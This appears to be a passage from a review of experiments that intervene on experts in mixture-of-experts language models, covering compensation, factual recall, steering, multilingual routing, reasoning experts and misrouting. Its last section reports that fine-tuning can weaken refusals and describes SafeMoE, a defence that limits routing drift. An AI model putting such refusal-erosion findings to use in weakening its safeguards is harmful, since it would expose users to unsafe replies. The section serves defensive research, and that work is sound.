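Most of these interventions change several things at once. Blocking expert 6 brings in expert 1, so the experiment measures the difference between the two. Some researchers instead remove the expert's output without replacing it, which measures its whole contribution. Forcing expert 8 gives it half the weight, removes expert 6 and cuts expert 3's weight from 0.73 to 0.50. Any of these changes could explain the result.

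### Compensation and unfamiliar routes

Blocking an expert may have little effect because the rest of the model compensates. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) reports a test that removed the highest-weighted experts from OLMoE in one layer at a time. In the tested layers between 0 and 9, removing seven of the eight selected experts raised the average loss by less than 0.083, which corresponds to a fall of at most about 8 percent in the probability of the actual next token. At the last layer, removing two experts raised the loss by 0.155, and removing seven raised it by 0.431, which corresponds to a fall in that probability of about 35 percent. Blocking one expert in the earlier layers will therefore usually look harmless, however the researcher chose it.

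Two different codes can also produce similar outputs within a layer. *Routing Drift Alone Does Not Diagnose Failure in Merged MoE LLMs* (2026) examines models made by combining the parameters of several trained models. The routers in these merged models often choose different experts than the original routers did. For the same hidden state, the outputs of the old and new routes had an average cosine similarity of 0.90 to 0.98, although the experts that differed had nearly unrelated outputs. Random routes that kept the same number of original experts still reached roughly 0.75 to 0.86, so the shared experts probably account for much of the similarity.

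How well a layer can compensate for blocked experts seems to vary between models. *Depth-Aware Sensitivity Analysis of Mixture-of-Experts Models via Magnitude-Based Expert Masking* (2026) reports that routing in the last ten layers of a 40-layer model does not strongly favour any expert, and suggests that when experts there are blocked, their tokens go to similar experts. In OLMoE, by contrast, the last layer was the most sensitive.

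The opposite mistake is to treat damage as evidence of what an expert does. An expert is trained only on the tokens its router sends it, and later layers are trained only on the resulting mixtures. A forced expert may receive hidden states unlike any it was trained on, and its output may then disrupt the later layers. The usual control applies the same intervention to random experts, but it is fair only if those experts run about as often as the ones being tested. A failed intervention is also ambiguous, because the change may have been too small, as with expert 114 in Qwen3.5.

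### Restoring one expert's part in a fact

Lu, Modarressi and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models*, used restoration to look for experts that help a model recall facts. They gave Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base prompts such as "Virginia State Route 33 is located in" and measured how far the model's raw score for the right next token ("Virginia") exceeded its score for a wrong one ("Milan"). They then added random noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens, which shrank the gap. Finally, they copied the combined expert output of one layer, at the last token, from the normal run into the noisy one:

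rescue = gap after restoring − gap in the noisy run

They chose the layer using 128 facts and tested it on 128 others. Layer 44, the fourth from last, had the largest rescue in the test, at 0.90, followed by layer 42 at 0.59. A rescue of 0.90 multiplies the odds of the right token over the wrong one by about 2.5.

To divide this effect among experts, Lu and colleagues restored each expert's contribution (its gate weight times its output) separately. At layer 44, restoring expert 69 alone gave a rescue of 0.46, about half the layer's total, while restoring one of the other selected experts at random gave about 0.06 on average. Using expert 69's contribution from a different fact gave −0.03. The expert's output must therefore carry something about the particular fact, rather than just raising the right answer's score for any question.

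Restoring expert 69 made the right token more probable in 67 percent of cases, but never made it the model's top prediction. The size of the effect also depended on the kind of fact. The rescue averaged more than 1 for the location of a company's headquarters or of an administrative area, but only 0.02 for the genre of a work and 0.04 for a sports player's position. Each average covers only five to seven cases, but the pattern would fit an expert that mainly helps with place names.

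Lu and colleagues kept the routing fixed throughout. When they calculated an expert's contribution, they did not let the router select a replacement or rescale the other experts' weights. The result therefore describes what expert 69 contributes when it runs, but does not show whether another expert would have supplied the same information if the router could not select expert 69.

They found a different pattern in Mixtral-8x7B. The expert they picked at layer 19 rescued less than the other active expert in that layer. Restoring both experts reproduced the layer's effect and beat restoring random pairs by 0.30 on average. Finding the layer that matters for a fact therefore doesn't guarantee that a single expert there is responsible.

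### Steering experts by their labels

If an expert's label is right, forcing the expert should produce more of what the label describes, and blocking it should produce less. Ternovtsii and Bilak tested this in *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*, using a research model in which experts are unusually easy to label. Each expert reads the hidden state h along one direction, d, and writes along another, u:

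expert output = u × f(d · h)

Here f is a fixed function that turns one number into another. The expert's output always lies along u, so multiplying u by the model's matrix for scoring next tokens shows which words the expert promotes. Ternovtsii and Bilak do this for every expert and call the result a semantic dictionary. One expert in the last layer promotes "before", "after", "prior" and "earlier", and another promotes European capitals. By their own inspection, about 15 percent of the 8,192 experts have one clear category and 65 percent are moderately mixed.

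Ternovtsii and Bilak steered a model that places tokens and experts in a shared space and sends each token to the nearest experts. They moved each token's position towards a chosen expert. Steering towards an expert for time raised the probability of time words by a median of 321 percent over 44 prompts, including prompts unrelated to time, such as "The recipe calls for". Steering towards a place expert raised the probability of place words by a median of 56 percent over 39 prompts.

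This is strong evidence that routing can control word choice in this model, but it does not show that a single expert is responsible. Moving a token's position changes its distance to every expert in the layer, so the token can also be routed to experts near the target. These side effects are visible when two targets are in the same layer. In one test, time steering alone raised time words by 567 percent. It raised them by only 41 percent when combined with place steering in the same layer, but by 513 percent when combined with number steering in a different layer.

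Blocking gives a cleaner test of single experts. Blocking the time expert lowered the probability the model gave to time words by 34 percent, and also blocking up to 99 of its neighbours made no further difference. Blocking the place expert lowered the probability of place words by 23 percent. Blocking random experts had no effect, but each layer has 1,024 experts and runs only a few per token, so a random expert would seldom have been running. A better control would block other experts that were running.

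Ternovtsii and Bilak also rewrote the place expert's output direction. The probability of place words fell by 46 percent on prompts about places and did not change on unrelated prompts. This is their most convincing result because the routing stayed the same and only one expert's output changed.

The model has at most 84 million parameters and was trained only on Wikipedia articles. An expert in Qwen3 contains many neurons and can write in many directions, so one list of words may describe it poorly. The religious-word experiment by Athmaram, Rao and Ma suggests that vocabulary can also be steered in Qwen3-30B-A3B, though they forced experts at 16 layers.

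### Routing other languages more like English

A more practical use of steering is to help a model apply in one language what it can already do in another. In *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts*, Bandarkar, Yang and colleagues (2025) first compared how four models route the same sentences in English and 12 other languages. They averaged the routers' probabilities over each sentence and measured the distance from the English averages, adjusting for how concentrated the routing was at each layer. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, routing for every other language differed most from English in the first and last layers and least in the middle ones.

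Models usually scored highest on a reading test in the languages they routed most like English. In OLMoE's middle layers, a language's routing distance from English had a correlation of −0.80 to −0.95 with accuracy. The correlation was −0.40 to −0.60 in gpt-oss-20b, and Qwen3 fell in between. The amount of training text could produce this correlation by itself, since more text in a language could both improve accuracy and make the model's hidden states more like those for English.

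To test for a causal effect, the researchers looked for mathematics experts, those that ran much more often on English mathematics problems than on general English text. For Qwen3 they required a difference of at least 30 percentage points, which left 22 experts in layers 8 to 35. They added half a standard deviation to these experts' router logits on every token, then tested the model on 250 school mathematics problems translated into ten languages. They used the same method in Phi-3.5-MoE, but in gpt-oss-20b they forced the router to select the experts.

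| Model | Experts steered | English, before and after | Ten other languages, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 22 | 95.2%, 94.8% | 76.4%, 78.0% |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 12 | 88.0%, 85.6% | 57.5%, 58.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 9 | 89.6%, 89.2% | 68.9%, 71.5% |

Scores in English fell slightly in all three models. If the steered experts simply made a model better at mathematics, English scores should have risen too. This fits the researchers' explanation that the models already send English problems to these experts but send problems in other languages to them too rarely.

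The best-known example of the gain is Bengali, where Qwen3's score rises from 77.6 to 82.4 percent in the paper's opening figure. The detailed results start from the same score but end at 79.6 percent. The ten-language average of 78.0 percent is consistent with the lower score, so the improvement was probably 2 points, or 5 of the 250 problems. Results for single languages vary a lot at this sample size, with Qwen3 gaining 4.0 points in Russian and losing 4.4 in Thai.

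The averages are better evidence because all three models improved, and they also gained 0.7 to 1.0 points on medical questions. Bandarkar and colleagues report that the gains are statistically significant across languages. However, they tuned the steering strength and the cut-off for choosing experts separately for each model, which can inflate small gains if the tuning uses the test problems.

The location of the change mattered more than its strength. Steering layers slightly outside the middle range lowered scores considerably, and blocking experts never helped. Routing therefore has some causal effect on how well mathematical ability carries over between languages, but it explains little of the gap. Qwen3 scored 18.8 points lower in the other languages than in English, and steering closed about 8 percent of that difference.

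### "Cognitive experts" in large reasoning models

Larger gains seemed possible in May 2025, when Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Two Experts Are All You Need for Steering Thinking*, reported that amplifying two experts raised DeepSeek-R1's score on competition mathematics by 10 points. They looked for experts linked to the marker that opens a model's written reasoning. Let p(m) be the share of tokens that are this marker, p(e) the share that use expert e, and p(m, e) the share for which both are true. The strength of the link is then

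score = log₂[p(m, e) / (p(m) × p(e))] / −log₂ p(m, e)

The score is 0 if the expert and the marker are unrelated and 1 if they always occur together. For example, if one token in 1,000 is the marker, an expert that runs on every marker and on one token in 32 overall (the average for DeepSeek-R1) would score 0.5. The researchers subtracted each expert's scores for the closing marker and for the word "Alternatively" to favour experts involved in starting to reason. They called the experts with the highest totals cognitive experts, and described the idea as hypothetical.

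The opening marker appears about once per reply and is a fixed part of the format, so an expert linked to it could be handling formatting. The better test is the intervention, which multiplied the gate weights of the top two experts by 64 whenever the router selected them. The first column of results below comes from one reply per problem, generated by always choosing the most probable next token. The second averages 16 randomly sampled replies per problem.

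| Model and problems | One reply, before and after | Sixteen sampled replies, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, AIME 2024 | 73.3%, 83.3% | 74.8%, 76.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1, AIME 2025 | 63.3%, 73.3% | 68.5%, 67.7% |
| Qwen3-235B, AIME 2024 | 86.7%, 86.7% | 84.0%, 85.0% |
| Qwen3-235B, AIME 2025 | 66.7%, 73.3% | 82.7%, 82.1% |

With 16 replies per problem, the average change over the four rows is 0.2 points. Wang and colleagues suggest that random sampling dilutes the effect, but chance is a simpler explanation, because each set has only 30 problems and a 10-point gain is three more correct answers. Even without steering, Qwen3-235B's single-reply score on AIME 2025 was 16 points below its sampled average, which shows how unreliable one reply per problem can be. Wang and colleagues also chose the number of experts and the multiplier by trying dozens of combinations on AIME 2024.

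Multiplying a gate weight by 64 also takes the layer's output far outside its normal range. When the researchers rescaled the weights to sum to one again, DeepSeek-R1's gain on AIME 2025 disappeared. At a multiplier of 512, amplifying the top five experts reduced accuracy to zero and the model repeated meaningless tokens, while amplifying two random experts left accuracy at 63 percent. These results are good evidence that the chosen experts strongly influence the output, but they don't support the claim that amplifying them improves reasoning.

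### Blocking the experts used for planning

In the later *Routes of Reasoning*, Wang, Fayyaz and Peng used different models and a different way of choosing experts, and they too found no reliable gain in accuracy from boosting those experts. After identifying six kinds of reasoning from the routers, they changed how much of each kind a model does. They ranked experts by how much more often each one ran in segments with a given label, then forced or blocked the top-ranked experts. They chose the settings on problems separate from the ones used for testing.

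In all 16 combinations of four models (including Qwen3 and Qwen3.6) and four benchmarks, the chosen settings blocked planning experts, sometimes along with others, and the models wrote fewer tokens. The median reduction was 30.4 percent, and the largest was 63.3 percent, for Qwen3.6 on cryptography questions. Accuracy never fell by more than half a point. Blocking equally large random sets of experts made replies longer in 14 of the 16 cases, so disrupting routing in general cannot explain the reduction. In every case, asking the model to be concise reduced length less than blocking the chosen experts did.

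On 100 mathematics problems, blocking 200 planning experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B cut the number of tokens by 22 percent. Blocking reflection experts increased it by 5 percent, and blocking execution experts, which are linked to calculation, increased it by 52 percent. Long replies contain many sentences that check earlier work. Wang, Fayyaz and Peng explain that each new round of checking starts with a plan, such as "Let me compute it directly", so discouraging the plan prevents the whole round.

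They tested this by splitting Qwen3.6's replies at the point where the model first stated an answer. Blocking the experts only before that point changed little. The first answer came after 422 tokens instead of 441, and the rest of the reply was as long as usual. Blocking them only after that point shortened replies as much as blocking them throughout, and raised accuracy from 84 to 97 percent. Some of that rise may come from replies that would otherwise have reached the length limit.

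In another test, the model continued twice from each of 314 points after the first answer, once with normal routing and once with the planning experts blocked. Both continuations used the same preceding text and random seed. With normal routing, the next plan opened a new approach in 23 cases and wrapped up in 23. With the planning experts blocked, it opened a new approach in 11 cases and wrapped up in 68. Because the preceding text was identical, the routing edit must have caused the difference.

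This is the strongest causal evidence linking experts to a behaviour in the Qwen models, but it concerns large groups of experts. Two hundred is about 3 percent of Qwen3's 6,144. The random sets may also have contained experts that run less often than the planning experts, so a control matched for how often experts run would make the comparison stronger.

### Would another route have been better?

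Researchers who steer routers assume that the routers' choices can be improved. Yoon, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Experts Misrouted?*, measured the possible improvement by substituting whole routes. They took Qwen3-30B-A3B's correct solutions to hard mathematics problems and stopped at each token. At one layer, they replaced the router's eight experts with each of 32 other sets of eight in turn, so every route needed the same amount of computation. They drew these sets from the 32 highest-scoring experts by adding random noise to the logits. For each set, they ran the rest of the model and recorded the probability of the solution's next token.

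The table shows results for the last layer, with tokens sorted by the average probability of the actual token under the 32 alternative routes.

| Tokens | Average over alternative routes | Share of tokens | Router's route is the best of 33 | Probability with router's route | Probability with best route |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | above 90% | 78.7% | 51.9% | 99.6% | 99.8% |
| Ambiguous | 50% to 90% | 14.3% | 1.5% | 77.9% | 88.9% |
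| Fragile | 50% or less | 6.9% | 0.8% | 40.2% | 60.6% |

Almost any route works well for confident tokens, including the one the router chooses. The router's choice is hardly ever the best for fragile tokens, where the best alternative raises the probability of the next token by 20 points. This gap was 11 points at the first layer, and it ranged from 12 to 25 points in the last layers of gpt-oss-20b, DeepSeek-V2-Lite and OLMoE.

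The gap overstates how badly the router performs, because the researchers pick the best route after seeing the next token, and any set of 32 random variations will include some that happen to favour that token. The rank of the router's route is more informative. If that route were no different from the others, it would be the best 3 percent of the time and in the top ten 30 percent of the time. For fragile tokens, it was the best 0.8 percent of the time and in the top ten 36.7 percent of the time. A route made of the highest-scoring experts is probably less extreme than the random variations, so it would seldom be the best or the worst. The researchers call the router "uninformative" on these tokens, which describes this result better than "misrouted".

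A fragile token may also have had several good alternatives. If a solution could continue with either "so" or "thus", a route that makes the word the model wrote more likely is not better. Yoon and colleagues acknowledge that, for this reason, their measure may exaggerate the room for improvement.

They trace the problem to training. Let C be the loss for one token, sⱼ the router logit of expert j, gⱼ its gate weight, Eⱼ its output and m the layer's combined output. If expert j ran, the effect of its logit on the loss is

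∂C/∂sⱼ = gⱼ × ∇C · (Eⱼ − m)

where ∇C shows how the loss changes with m. If expert j did not run, the effect is zero. In the toy layer, training can adjust the balance between experts 3 and 6, but it never learns whether expert 1 would have done better than expert 6 for that token. Load balancing makes the router try more experts, but it only takes into account how often they run, and not whether they improve the prediction.

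Yoon and colleagues tested whether a router could learn to choose better routes in advance by retraining only the last layer's router, which holds less than 0.001 percent of the model's parameters. For each difficult token in about 2,000 correct solutions, they trained it to prefer the best sampled route over its current one. They then sampled 160 solutions to each problem from three mathematics competitions. Qwen3 and gpt-oss-20b both became slightly more likely to solve a problem at least once in a given number of attempts.

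The reason for that improvement is less clear. When the updated Qwen3 router processed the original model's solutions, its route was the best on 1.9 percent of fragile tokens, up from 0.6 percent. But the average probability of the actual next token in that group fell from 37.5 to 35.0 percent. The two averages cover slightly different tokens because the researchers re-sorted the tokens for each router. Training the same router on the same solutions with the ordinary loss would show how much of the benefit comes from comparing routes.

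### Refusals and fine-tuning

Experts that run more on harmful prompts are not reliably the ones that control refusal. Research on defenses provides other evidence by keeping routing in place while the rest of a model changes. Companies often let customers fine-tune a model (train it further on their own examples), and even harmless examples can weaken its refusals. Kim, Song and colleagues (2025) found in *Defending MoE LLMs against Harmful Fine-Tuning via Safety Routing Alignment* that the routing of harmful prompts also drifts during fine-tuning. In three models, the drift and the share of unsafe replies rose together.

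Both grow as training continues, so the correlation alone says little about cause. The researchers then developed SafeMoE, which adds a penalty for drift during fine-tuning:

penalty = average of KL(original router's shares ‖ current router's shares)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and the average covers every layer and the last token of each of 100 harmful prompts. The table gives the percentage of replies to harmful requests that a separate safety model judged unsafe.

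| Model | Before fine-tuning | After ordinary fine-tuning | After fine-tuning with SafeMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | 0 | 62 | 5 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1 | 67 | 4 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 2 | 84 | 7 |

The OLMoE training data mixed 500 harmful examples with 5,000 dialogue summaries, while the other two models received only harmful examples. Qwen3 scored 88.8 percent on general knowledge with SafeMoE and 89.1 percent without it. In OLMoE, applying the penalty to the upper half of the layers worked about as well as applying it to all of them, and the full method added only 2 percent to training time.

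SafeMoE is therefore an effective defence in these tests, but they do not establish that the choice of experts preserves refusals. A router's scores depend on the hidden state, so fine-tuning can keep the penalty low by keeping the hidden states of harmful prompts close to the original ones. Those hidden states are also inputs to attention and the experts, and could preserve refusals through either. A more direct test would fine-tune a model without the penalty, then replay the original model's expert choices on harmful prompts. If refusals returned, the choice of experts would be part of the cause. Otherwise, the penalty probably works mainly by preserving the hidden states.
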